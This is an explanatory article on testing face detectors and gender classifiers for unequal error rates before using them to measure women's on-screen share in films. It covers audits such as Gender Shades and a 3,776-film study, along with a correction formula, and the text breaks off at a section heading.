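# Testing face-based gender classifiers for unequal errors before using them on a new set of films

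## How software counts women and men on screen

Researchers studying gender in film often compare how much screen time women and men get. They used to measure this by watching films and filling in coding sheets. Since the mid-2010s, some have used programs that take still frames from a film, find the faces, label each one female or male, and add up the labels.

Software counts women and men on screen mainly with two models. A face detector draws a box around each face it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. A gender classifier then labels each cropped face "female" or "male". Both models make errors, and if they err more often on women's faces than on men's, the final percentage can be wrong. Adding more films does not fix this, because errors in one direction do not cancel out.

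### From film frames to a percentage

A cinema film runs at 24 frames a second, so a two-hour film has 172,800 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical and each one takes computing time to process, so researchers usually sample frames at a fixed interval. Sampling three frames a second leaves 21,600 images, and sampling one frame a second leaves 7,200.

The face detector then scans the sampled frames and returns the pixel coordinates of a box and a confidence score for each face. *FaceDetail*, a page of Amazon's documentation for its image-analysis service Rekognition, defines this score as the confidence that the box contains a face and not another object, such as a tree. The researcher sets a minimum score and drops every box below it. A low minimum lets wallpaper patterns into the count as faces, while a high one excludes real faces in shadow or in profile. Microsoft's detector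 also does not find faces smaller than 36 by 36 pixels in a frame of up to 1920 by 1080, according to Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, which excludes many people at the back of a crowd.

Next, the program crops each box out of the frame and passes the crop to the gender classifier, which outputs a number. In some systems the number is a probability that the face is female, and in others it is a raw score with no fixed scale. A threshold, usually 0.5 for probabilities, converts the number into a label, so faces at 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one female face.

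The label describes appearance. AWS's *Gender* warns that Rekognition might label a male actor female if he wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role, and recommends the labels for statistics about groups, which is how film researchers use them. The standard to hold such a label against is perceived gender, meaning the gender that human viewers assign to a person on screen from appearance. (Whether software should assign gender at all is a separate dispute.)

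The last step is a division:

female face share = faces counted as female ÷ all faces counted

The software counts each face in each sampled frame. At three frames a second, an actress in a ten-second close-up adds 30 female faces, and ten male extras who cross the background for one second add 30 male faces. The female face share therefore measures how much of the visible face time is female, so a film with equal numbers of male and female characters can score well below 50%.

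### Measuring the errors

Suppose a detector has found 100 faces in a film, and human viewers have gone through them and labelled 30 female and 70 male. The classifier has labelled the same 100 faces. Crossing the two sets of labels gives a confusion matrix (the numbers are invented):

| | Model: female | Model: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: female** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **People: male** | 2 | 68 | 70 |
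| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The model's labels match the viewers' on 24 + 68 = 92 faces, so overall accuracy is 92%. But six of the eight mismatches are women's faces, which make up less than a third of the total.

Recall is the share of the faces people label female (or male) that the model gets right. Here it is 80% for women (24 of 30) and 97% for men (68 of 70). The difference doesn't show in overall accuracy because most of the faces are men's. A classifier that labelled every face male would still be 70% accurate on this film.

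Precision is the share of the model's labels for each gender that people agree with. People agree with 24 of the 26 female labels, or 92%, and 68 of the 74 male labels, also 92%.

The same table has a gap of 17 percentage points in recall and almost none in precision. A performance gap is the difference between women and men in one error measure, so the phrase means very little unless the writer names the measure.

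The detector also has a recall, which is the share of real faces it finds. The classifier's confusion matrix leaves out any face the detector misses, so the classifier could label all 100 faces above correctly even if the detector had missed another 20, most of them women's.

### Who counts faces, and why

The best-known early project came from the Geena Davis Institute on Gender in Media. According to Google's *The women missing from the silver screen*, the actor Geena Davis founded the institute in 2007 after noticing how few female characters appeared in the films her daughter watched. Its researchers watched films one by one and logged what they saw, which was slow. With funding from Google.org, the institute, Google and engineers at the University of Southern California then built the Geena Davis Inclusion Quotient (GD-IQ), which measures screen time from faces and speaking time from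 voices.

The appendix to the Geena Davis Institute's *The Reel Truth* describes how the software classifies faces. The software follows each face from frame to frame and groups its detections into a "face-track". It keeps detections with a confidence above 0.25, a threshold the team chose by experiment, then averages the gender probability over the track and labels the whole track female if the average exceeds 0.5. Averaging can correct brief errors, such as when a face turns away for half a second, but it can't correct the label of a face that the classifier gets wrong in every frame.

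For the 100 top-grossing non-animated films of 2015, the institute put men's screen time at 28.5% and women's at 16.0%. The appendix defines the measure as a share of all faces, but the two figures add up to only 44.5%, so they cannot be that and are presumably shares of running time. Dividing women's figure by the sum gives a female share of 36%, which matches the share Google reports for the top 100 live-action films of each year from 2014 to 2016. The institute credited the tool with "a precision that is not possible with the human eye or ear", but it gave no error rates for women's and men's faces, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the films and how much from the classifier. A moderate gap in recall probably would not account for a difference as large as 36 to 64, but it might account for a change of two or three points between years.

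Jang, Lee and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, objected to the standard measure, the Bechdel test, which a film passes if two female characters talk to each other about something other than a man. The test needs a human judge, considers only dialogue, and gives only a pass or fail. Asian Scientist's *Detecting Gender Stereotypes In Film* (2019) describes what the team did instead. They took 40 Hollywood and South Korean films from 2017 and 2018, reduced them from 24 frames a second to three, and computed eight measures, including how long women and men were on screen, how much of the frame they filled, what emotions their faces showed and what objects appeared near them. Women appeared less often than men. They were shown with furniture more often than men were, and with cars about half as often. To analyze the faces, the team used Microsoft's Face API, a commercial service that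 returns a list of attributes for each face in an image.

Since 2022 the French broadcasting regulator, Arcom, has used the free toolbox inaFaceAnalyzer in a yearly report on women's representation, alongside the figures that channels declare. Engineers at the National Audiovisual Institute (INA) built the toolbox. INA keeps more than 22 million hours of television and radio, and has run studies of up to a million hours since 2018. For every face, the toolbox lists the frame, the bounding box, the detection confidence, the raw gender score and the final label. It can also write the boxes and labels back onto the video so that a person can check them. INA says its models appear to reduce gender, age and racial bias, but this claim applies to the material on which it evaluated them.

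The method keeps spreading, and a later project counted faces across 3,776 films. The Geena Davis Institute left out animated films because its tool could not process their characters. Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, built a pipeline that recognises animated characters and ran it on 224 popular animated films from 1980 to 2025. Overall, female representation was similar to that in live action. Female characters were far more common among humans than among animals and other non-humans, which were largely male.

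### Gender Shades

Evidence of unequal errors is about as old as these tools. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested nine gender classification algorithms and found accuracy on women's faces 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points lower than on men's. Few people outside the field noticed until 2018, when *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++.

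The audit's main novelty was its test set. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing sets of face images and found that most of the people in them were lighter-skinned (79.6% in one, 86.2% in the other), so a classifier could fail on darker-skinned women and still score well overall. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for their range of skin tones and the high share of women in their parliaments. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and based gender labels on names, titles and the look of the photograph.

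They ran the three services in April and May 2017. The error rates below are the share of each group that a service mislabelled (100% minus recall).

| Error rate (%) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
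| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The top row shows the overall accuracy a vendor might have advertised, with between 88% and 94% of faces classified correctly. Accuracy was 8 to 21 percentage points lower for women than for men. Most of that gap came from darker-skinned women, who were 21.3% of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each service's errors.

The column headings in "Gender Shades" can mislead. The paper prints recall under "positive predictive value", which normally means precision, and precision under "true positive rate", which normally means recall. Its test set has about 566 women and 704 men. If Microsoft's service classified 89.3% of the women and 97.4% of the men correctly, it labelled about 505 women and 18 men female. That means 96.5% of its "female" labels were correct, which is its precision, but the paper prints 96.5 as the true positive rate.

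Some of the African portraits were worse photographs, with more variation in pose and lighting, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone. These came from one parliament, had consistent lighting and included people of many skin types. The pattern held, and every error Microsoft's service made there was on a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru did not conclude that skin tone itself caused the errors, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. Because their sample consisted of posed portraits, they expected higher error rates on less controlled images. Film frames are much less controlled than posed portraits.

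### What the vendors changed

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's was down to about 1.5%, while IBM's was still about 17%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates on darker-skinned women of 31.4% and 22.5%, respectively.

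According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the study shows that improvement was possible but does not prove that the first audit, which publicly named companies, caused it. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too.

Amazon disputed the audit's result. According to VentureBeat, the company said that its own tests of an updated Rekognition found no difference in accuracy across ethnic groups, and complained that the audit did not state its confidence threshold. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepted that some systems do worse on darker and female faces, but argued that the audit overstated the problem by ignoring the confidence score that most tools attach to each label (ITIF 2019).

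The confidence threshold changes the measured error a great deal. IBM reported an error of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own replica of the audit, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The main visible difference was that IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%. Someone counting faces in films can't tell from the lower error how many faces the threshold removed, or whose. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were near 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would have removed a larger share of darker-skinned women.

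IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020 and shut its service down. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its Face API would stop predicting gender, along with emotion and several other attributes, because such predictions could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. New customers lost access to these predictions on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. As of May 2026, Microsoft still offered face detection to approved customers but listed gender as retired. Microsoft's service had the smallest error on darker-skinned women in the 2018 retest, and Jang, Lee and Lee used it for their 2019 analysis, so nobody can now rerun that analysis exactly. In September 2026, AWS still documented a predicted gender for every face.

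Free models that run on a researcher's own computer can't be changed or withdrawn by a vendor halfway through a study, but they are still less accurate on women's faces than on men's. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tests three of them, DeepFace, FairFace and InsightFace, on faces made by image generators. DeepFace labelled at least 98.5% of the male faces correctly. Among female faces made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, it correctly labelled 68.7% of those generated as "happy" and 11.3% of those generated as "unhappy". InsightFace correctly labelled 84.8% and 28.5% of the same two groups.

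Those are synthetic portraits, so the exact rates will not carry over to film, but the effect of expression might. According to Asian Scientist, the KAIST team found that films tended to show women with sad, frightened or surprised faces and men with angry ones.

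## Why the models must be tested on the films themselves

Published accuracy scores for gender classifiers come from particular sets of pictures, mostly photographs. A classifier can make many more errors on film frames, which differ from those photographs. The researchers who counted faces across 3,776 films found this when they checked the software on their own films before trusting its counts.

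### An audit of 3,776 films

In *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies*, Mazières, Menezes and Roth (2020) studied how women's share of on-screen faces had changed over three decades. They started with 13,662 films that people were sharing on a peer-to-peer network in December 2019 and matched them to records in the film database IMDb. They dropped documentaries, animation and films with incomplete records, and kept those released from 1985 to 2019. They took one frame every two seconds, which produced 12.4 million images, and used the face detector and gender classifier in the computing program Mathematica. The detector found close to 10 million faces in about 6.6 million of the images, an average of 2,596 faces per film.

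The researchers knew that the literature reported accuracies well above 90% for both kinds of model. But such scores vary with the images, and they suspected that film frames were unusual images. So they drew 1,000 frames at random, each from a different film and with exactly one detected face. The classifier had labelled 500 of these faces female and 500 male.

Volunteers used a web page that showed one frame at a time, with a box around the detected face. They judged whether the box held a face, whether the gender assigned to it was right, and whether the detector had missed any other face in the frame. The researchers invited people on their research centre's internal mailing list to review as many frames as they could. They received 4,938 reviews, about five per frame, and took the most frequent answer for each frame as correct. The results were very similar when they kept only the frames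 on which every reviewer agreed.

Each frame gave two observations about the detector, one for the box and one for the rest of the frame:

| | People: face | People: no face |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector: face (inside the box)** | 977 | 23 |
| **Detector: no face (rest of the frame)** | 137 | 863 |

The detector was right in 1,840 of 2,000 observations, or 92%, about the rate expected from the literature. Most of its errors were missed faces. The 92% counts every frame with no face left to find as a success, so it is higher than the share of real faces the detector found. In these frames it found 977 real faces and missed at least 137, so its recall was at most 88%. The audit did not record whether the missed faces were women's or men's. It also left out the roughly 5.8 million frames in which the detector found nothing, and any face in those frames would be one it missed.

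The gender classifier did much worse:

| | People: female | People: male | People: undecided | People: no face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier: female** | 304 | 162 | 18 | 16 | 500 |
| **Classifier: male** | 75 | 410 | 8 | 7 | 500 |

Reviewers agreed with the classifier on 714 of the 951 faces they could label, an accuracy of 75.1%. A coin toss would score about 50%. Mazières and colleagues reported 73.9%, but their sum of the errors seems to contain a mistake, because it includes the 8 undecided male labels and leaves out the 16 female labels on boxes with no face.

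The classifier's female labels were also less reliable than its male ones. Reviewers agreed with 65% of the female labels and 84.5% of the male labels. In the sample, it labeled 162 men's faces female and only 75 women's faces male, and the researchers concluded that it overcounted women. Because the sample has equal numbers of female and male labels by design, it must be re-weighted to estimate the size of the overcount in the films. The commercial services in the "Gender Shades" audit erred in the other direction, so a researcher who knew only that audit would have expected software to undercount women in films.

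Mazières and colleagues also divided the films into four consecutive periods with equal numbers of films, and found that the classifier overcounted women significantly more in earlier films than in later ones. For the newest period, 2014 to 2019, they put accuracy at about 78%, with the same proportion of errors in each direction. The published table pools all the years, so it does not show the error rates for the oldest period. If the sampled films were spread evenly over the periods, each period's error rates are based on only about 250 frames.

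An error that shrinks over time is a serious problem for a study of change. If software overcounts women in films from 1990 but not in films from 2016, the raw counts will understate how much women's share rose. The researchers therefore corrected each period separately, and found average female face shares of 27% for 1985 to 1998 and 44.9% for 2014 to 2019.

The audit also sampled no frames with two or more faces, which probably makes the software look better than it was. People in group shots tend to be further from the camera and to look at each other, so the models may well do worse on them. In 2014 to 2019, about 74% of the frames with any detected face had exactly one, and across the whole corpus, frames with a face had about 1.5 faces on average. Roughly half of all the faces counted therefore came from frames with two or more.

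The audit cannot establish how much of the drop from over 90% to 75% is due to the films. The researchers gave no score for Mathematica's classifier on ordinary photographs, so it may have been weak on those too. In *Gender bias in popular movies*, their plain-language account of the study, Mazieres, Menezes and Roth say the method behind the Geena Davis Institute's tool uses better algorithms than their own. Finding out how much the images matter requires running the same classifier on different sets of images.

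### One classifier, four sets of photographs

Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, did this. The purpose of the paper was to show that captions can make a classifier fairer during training, but the ordinary classifiers that it uses for comparison are more useful here. Krishnan trained them all on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and tested them on CelebA photographs that they had not seen. Krishnan then tested the same classifiers on three other sets of photographs:

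- DiveFace, with 139,677 images divided equally among three broad ethnic groups
- UTKFace, with more than 20,000 images of people from newborns to the age of 116
- FairFace, with 108,501 images chosen to balance seven racial groups

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent. The first classifier learned from images alone, and the other two also learned from automatically written captions.

| Classifier | CelebA | DiveFace | UTKFace | FairFace |
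|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 98.4 | 94.8 | 87.9 | 84.3 |
| TandemNet | 98.4 | 97.1 | 87.0 | 81.8 |
| CLIP-based | 98.3 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 87.2 |

The same three classifiers scored 11 to 17 points lower on FairFace than on CelebA. Their ranking also changed between datasets. Their CelebA scores were within 0.2 points of each other, which would give a researcher no reason to prefer one. But TandemNet scored about three points higher than the CLIP-based classifier on DiveFace and more than five points lower on FairFace.

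The gap in accuracy between women and men changed in size and direction across datasets and racial groups. On CelebA, the images-only classifier correctly classified 99.2% of the women and 97.3% of the men. On FairFace, it correctly classified 64.2% of Black women and 89.5% of Black men. Among Asian faces in UTKFace, the gap was about as large but reversed, with 93.5% of women and 68.8% of men classified correctly. A team studying Nigerian films and a team studying Japanese films could use this same classifier and get opposite biases.

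Part of the drop may come from the test sets' labels. FairFace and UTKFace both include small children, whose gender is often hard for people to judge from a face. A classifier also usually does best on the set it was trained on, so the CelebA score overstates its accuracy on other images. But the films researchers want to study, like the other three test sets, are images the classifier was not trained on.

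### Portraits and generated faces

There is also a FairFace classifier, trained on the FairFace photographs. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used it to study AI-generated faces. They first tested it on the Chicago Face Database, a set of posed portraits, where it classified gender with 97.0% accuracy. They then tested it on faces generated from prompts that named a gender, and its labels matched the prompts almost perfectly.

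In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) ran a similar check on 1,832 generated faces. On gender, FairFace scored 99.7%, a CLIP-based classifier 99.9%, and DeepFace 92.7%.

DeepFace's 92.7% accuracy across both genders is hard to reconcile with *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, where it mislabelled most of the women's faces generated as "unhappy". If about half of the 1,832 faces were women's, DeepFace must have been right about at least 85% of them, even if all its errors were on women. So on generated faces alone, its accuracy on women ranges from 11% to at least 85%, depending on the generator and the facial expression. FairFace does not seem to share this weakness. Wei and colleagues tested it on 4,000 faces for each of six emotions, and its gender recall never fell below 97%.

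Scores close to 100% on generated faces are poor evidence of how well a classifier will work on films. Wei and colleagues asked for front-facing, photorealistic portraits, which are about the easiest faces to classify. Both teams also removed images on which a face detector failed. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön kept only images in which the detector found exactly as many faces as the prompt asked for. Wei and colleagues replaced every image without a detected face, which removed cartoon-style pictures. They replaced images of fear most often, because several generators tended to draw frightened people with both hands over their faces. Film actors also cover their faces, and viewers still see them as women or men.

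### Detectors on animated films

The accuracy of face detectors also depends on the images. The best evidence comes from the extreme case of animation. Bamman and colleagues took 25 frames from each of 100 animated films and drew boxes by hand around all 3,700 faces in them. They then scored several detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one number, with 100 as the best score. A detected box counted as correct if the area it shared with a hand-drawn box was at least half the area the two covered together.

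They trained each detector once on photographs of real people and once on cartoon faces:

| Detector | Trained on photographs | Trained on cartoon faces |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 32.1 | 78.7 |
| YuNet | 37.4 | 66.1 |
| YOLO26-L | 39.7 | 80.8 |
| RT-DETR-L | 40.8 | 83.5 |

For comparison, members of the same group had earlier reported a score of 86.9 for detection in live-action Hollywood films, and the best detectors score about 92 on a hard benchmark of ordinary photographs. The detectors trained on photographs therefore scored less than half as high on animated films as a detector did on live action. Training on cartoon faces recovered most of the loss, and adding photographs made almost no further difference.

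A detector trained on human faces would probably miss the faces in *Cars*. Live action is much closer to photography, and the drop from 92 to 86.9 is small, though the two scores come from different studies and are only roughly comparable. But live-action films contain plenty of faces that don't look like those in photographs, such as actors in masks or heavy prosthetic make-up. A science fiction film may have many such faces and a courtroom drama none.

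### What the crop leaves out

The classifier uses only the part of the image inside the crop. A tight crop runs from the forehead to the chin and leaves out most of the hair, neck and clothes, which people use when they judge someone's gender. How much of these the crop includes depends on the detector's box and on the padding, which is the margin the program adds around the box before cropping.

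Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, measured how padding affects vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They showed each model 1,988 FairFace photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from each of seven racial groups, and asked whether the person was male or female. They tested each photograph with both a tight crop and a loose one that kept some of the background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

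| Model | Women, tight | Women, loose | Men, tight | Men, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 68.5 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 |
| LLaDA-V | 73.1 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | 90.4 | 97.6 | 80.2 | 93.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

MMaDA-MixCoT was 23 points worse on women than on men with the tight crop, but the gap was 0.1 points with the loose crop. Both tests used the same model and photographs, and only the crop margin differed.

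The first three models in the table are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes. LLaVA-1.5 writes its answer one piece at a time, as most language models do, and the padding made little difference to it or to the other two models of its kind. Atabuzzaman and Thomas suggest that the diffusion models get too little information from women's faces without the surroundings. That would explain the results for MMaDA-MixCoT and LLaDA-V, but not for LaViDa-LLaDA or its sister model LaViDa-Dream, which made most of their errors on men when the crop was tight. So nobody can tell in advance whether a tight crop will cause more errors on women or on men.

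Most film studies have used dedicated gender classifiers, which may react less to padding than these chatbots do. But a wider crop can affect other models too. Bamman and colleagues found that their best model for identifying animated characters from their faces rose in accuracy from 70% to 77% when they widened the crop by 25%. They note that the wider crop includes hair and some clothing.

Changing the detector can change the classifier's error rate, because a different detector draws different boxes. Testing the classifier on neat crops from a photograph collection therefore does not measure its error rate on the boxes that the study's detector will draw on its films. A wide margin around the face can also cause errors, since in a two-shot the crop may include a second person's hair or face.

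### Why film frames are harder

Mazières and colleagues did not test why their classifier erred so often, or why it did worse on older films. Several causes are likely, and some have better evidence than others.

There is direct evidence that face size affects gender classification. In *Detecting Faces, Visual Medium Types, and Gender in Historical Advertisements, 1950-1995*, Wevers and Smits (2020) adapted existing models to advertisements from those decades and reached high accuracy. Gender remained difficult to classify when the image of the face was poor or the face was relatively small or large. They thought better scaling might solve the size problem and image-enlarging software might help with poor images.

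Scaling matters because a classifier usually takes an input of fixed size, such as the 224 by 224 pixels that Krishnan's takes. A program has to stretch a smaller face to fit, which adds pixels without adding detail. In the 3,776 films, the median face filled 3.8% of the frame, but one face in five filled less than 1.36%. In a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is a box less than about 170 pixels on a side, and many copies of films have lower resolution. In an extreme close-up, the frame itself cuts off the hair and jaw before a program crops the face.

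A film camera typically exposes each frame for about a forty-eighth of a second, long enough for a turning head to blur. How often blurred faces reach the classifier depends on how the researcher picks frames. Some earlier studies took keyframes, the frames at which new shots begin, and these tend to be of better quality. Mazières and colleagues took frames at fixed times instead, because shot length varies with genre and year and they wanted a sample of what viewers see. An error rate measured on keyframes would probably be too low for a study that takes frames at fixed times.

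Pose and lighting also differ between portraits and films. People in portraits look into the camera, while actors mostly look at each other, so the classifier gets many profiles and half-turned heads. Cinematographers light a scene for mood, and may leave half of a face in the dark or turn all of it blue.

Film stock is a plausible cause of the worse results on older films. Older stock has visible grain, its colours can fade or shift, and the transfer from print to digital file adds flaws. Black-and-white films also lack the lip and skin colour that a classifier trained on colour photographs may rely on. None of the studies above separates the effect of film stock from the effects of other changes between 1985 and 2019.

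Hair and make-up changed too. Krishnan cites studies by Muthukumar and by Balakrishnan and colleagues that identified age, hair length and facial hair as important sources of unequal errors, particularly for women and for people with darker skin. If software counts too many women in films of the late 1980s, men's hair might be one reason. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by looking at the faces the classifier got wrong.

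Most of these causes stem from the training data. A classifier learns whatever features separate the pictures labelled female from those labelled male, whether or not they have much to do with gender. CelebA's annotators marked 40 attributes on each photograph, including lipstick, heavy make-up, earrings, neckties and beards. If most of the women in a training set wear lipstick and few of the men do, lipstick is a useful clue. But an actress who wears lipstick to a premiere probably won't wear it when playing a prisoner or a soldier, and many men in films wear make-up. A feature that works nearly every time in the training photographs can therefore fail for a whole film, and it will fail more often for whichever gender's costumes and make-up differ most from those in the photographs.

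These causes also overlap. A film from 1987 may have grainier images, longer hair on its men and fewer women than one from 2017, so researchers cannot attribute a difference in error between the two to any one of these. They can measure the errors without knowing the causes, but they need to consider possible causes when choosing which films and frames to test. An error rate from brightly lit recent comedies will not apply to old thrillers shot at night.

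### What a general benchmark is still good for

Testing on film frames requires someone to label them first. Public benchmarks are already labelled, so they are an easy way to narrow the choice of models.

A benchmark can rule out a model that does badly where its rivals do well. In the test by Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, DeepFace misclassified 7.3% of the generated faces, and the other two classifiers misclassified 0.3% or fewer. A classifier that does badly on clean, computer-generated faces is unlikely to be the best choice for film. But a lead of a point or two on a benchmark is no reason to drop the runner-up, because the three classifiers that were within 0.2 points of each other on CelebA were more than five points apart on FairFace.

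A benchmark is more useful the more closely it resembles the corpus. For live-action films, a detector's score on film frames is a better guide than its score on ordinary photographs, and for films from the 1950s, results on images from that period are more useful than results on recent ones. Using several benchmarks also helps, as does looking up the scores for the groups of people who appear in the films. A study of films with many Black actresses, for example, would need Krishnan's figure for Black women rather than the overall one.

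A researcher can also use a benchmark to check their own program. If a published classifier scores 97% on a set of portraits and the researcher's copy scores 85% on the same set, the cause is probably a mistake in the cropping or scaling, and it is better to find that before anyone labels the film frames.

After that, the team should test two or three candidates on the films. People's labels do not depend on the classifier, so the team can use one set of labelled film faces to score every candidate with almost no extra work.

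## How unequal errors change the measured share of women

A short formula relates the error rates from a test on film frames to the percentage of faces that a film study reports as women's. Before anyone labels a frame, a researcher can use the formula to work out how large the errors can be without making the result unreliable.

### From the true share to the measured share

Let p be the true female face share, meaning the share of all real faces in the sampled frames that human viewers would label female. Four rates separate it from the share the software reports:

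- r_F and r_M are the detector's recall on women's faces and on men's faces.
- e_F is the share of women's detected faces that the classifier labels male.
- e_M is the share of men's detected faces that the classifier labels female.

In this invented example, the frames contain 1,000 real faces, 350 of them women's, so p is 35%. The detector finds 80% of the women's faces (280) and 88% of the men's (572), or 852 in all. The classifier labels 20% of the 280 women's faces male, so 224 get a female label. It also labels 10% of the 572 men's faces female, which adds 57. The software therefore counts 281 female faces out of 852, or 33.0%.

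The same steps in symbols are:

measured share = [p·r_F·(1 − e_F) + (1 − p)·r_M·e_M] ÷ [p·r_F + (1 − p)·r_M]

The total number of faces does not appear in the formula, so a larger corpus has the same bias. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates*, give the example of 100,000 companies, of which 10,000 run webshops. A classifier that misses 1% of the webshops and mistakes 0.5% of the other companies for webshops will count about 10,350 webshops, or 3.5% too many. With a million companies and the same share of webshops, the excess would still be 3.5%.

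Detection affects the share only through the ratio of r_F to r_M, so a detector that misses half of all faces does not change the share if it misses women's and men's faces equally often. Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) counted faces in 244,038 hours of television for *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News*. Their detector's recall was 81% for 2010 and 67% for 2016, partly because it missed small faces in crowds. This drop would bias a comparison of the two years only if recall fell by a larger proportion for one gender, and the paper does not report recall separately for women and men.

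A researcher cannot assume which gender a detector will miss more often. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) compared 24 pairings of a detector with an image set and found a bias against masculine-looking people in 19 and against feminine-looking people in 4. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which detectors did better on women and another in which they did better on men.

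Detectors also draw boxes around things that are not faces, and the classifier labels these too. If f is the share of boxes that contain no face, and g is the share of those boxes that the classifier labels female, then:

share including false faces = (1 − f)·measured share + f·g

In the audit of 3,776 films, only a small share of the boxes contained no face, but the classifier had labelled most of those female. If 40% of all boxes in the corpus are labelled female, these false faces raise the female share by only about 0.4 percentage points.

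The formula is exact when the rates and the share describe the same faces. A researcher who measures the rates on one set of faces and applies them to another assumes that they are the same in both. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) states the usual version of this assumption: the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. In a film study, this would mean that a woman in a bright close-up is as likely to be labeled male as a woman at the back of a dark bar, which is unrealistic.

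### Why equal error rates still mislead

If the detector finds women's and men's faces equally often, the formula becomes simpler:

measured share = p·(1 − e_F) + (1 − p)·e_M

In another invented example, a classifier sorts 100 faces, 30 of them women's, and mislabels 10% of each gender. It labels 3 of the women's faces male and 7 of the men's faces female, so it counts 34 female faces. The measured share of women is four percentage points too high, even though the error rates are equal, because there are more men's faces to mislabel.

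The gender step has no net bias when the two groups of mislabelled faces are the same size:

p·e_F = (1 − p)·e_M

For any given pair of error rates, the measured share of women equals the true share only when the true share is p = e_M ÷ (e_F + e_M). Meertens and colleagues derive the same condition and show that precision equals recall at that share. If the true share is lower, the software overcounts women, and if it is higher, the software undercounts them. When the error rates are equal, the two shares match at 50%, so the software overcounts women whenever they make up less than half of the faces.

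The table applies the condition to published test results. The first three rows use the "Gender Shades" error rates, which were measured on portraits, so they illustrate the arithmetic but do not predict how those services would perform on films.

| Classifier | e_F (%) | e_M (%) | Share with no net bias (%) | Measured share if the true share is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 20 | 32.9 |
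| Face++, 2017 | 21.3 | 0.7 | 3 | 28.0 |
| IBM, 2017 | 20.3 | 5.6 | 22 | 31.5 |
| Cable news classifier | 6.24 | 1.24 | 17 | 33.6 |
| Mathematica, on films | 27.6 | 20.3 | 42 | 38.5 |

The last row needed a conversion, because the audit of the 3,776 films measured the classifier's precision and not its error rates on women and men. If women's true share was 34.5%, the average that Mazières and colleagues report for all the films, the measured precision implies that the classifier labelled about 383 of every 1,000 faces female, of which 250 were women's and 133 men's. The 617 faces it labelled male included 95 women's. It therefore mislabelled 95 of 345 women's faces (28%) and 133 of 655 men's faces (20%). These rates are rough because of the audit's limits, but the classifier was probably worse on women's faces than on men's and still overcounted women by almost four percentage points.

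The cable news classifier made about five times as many errors per face on women as on men, but this had only a small effect on the measured share of women. It labelled 28.9% of the faces in the news programmes female, and Hong and colleagues estimated from its error rates that the correct share was 30.4%. Their arithmetic seems to contain a mistake. Moving 5.0 million faces into the female count of 72.5 million and 2.0 million out of it gives 75.5 million, or 30.1%, not the 76.5 million they print. In a random sample of 6,000 faces, human annotators labelled 31.5% female, give or take 1.2 points.

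"Equal errors" can also mean equal precision, and then the bias may go the other way. Mazières and colleagues called the errors for 2014 to 2019 symmetric, so they used uncorrected labels to study how films frame women and men. Since they had sampled equal numbers of female and male labels, they probably meant that about 22% of each were wrong. In frames with a single face, the software labelled 40% of the faces female. If so, about 9 of every 100 such faces were men's faces labelled female and 13 were women's faces labelled male, which puts the true share of women near 44%. The researchers compared the uncorrected 40% with a corrected average of 44.9% for all faces, and suggested that films favour men more strongly when only one face is on screen. Most of that difference may come from correcting only one of the two figures.

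### Errors that cancel

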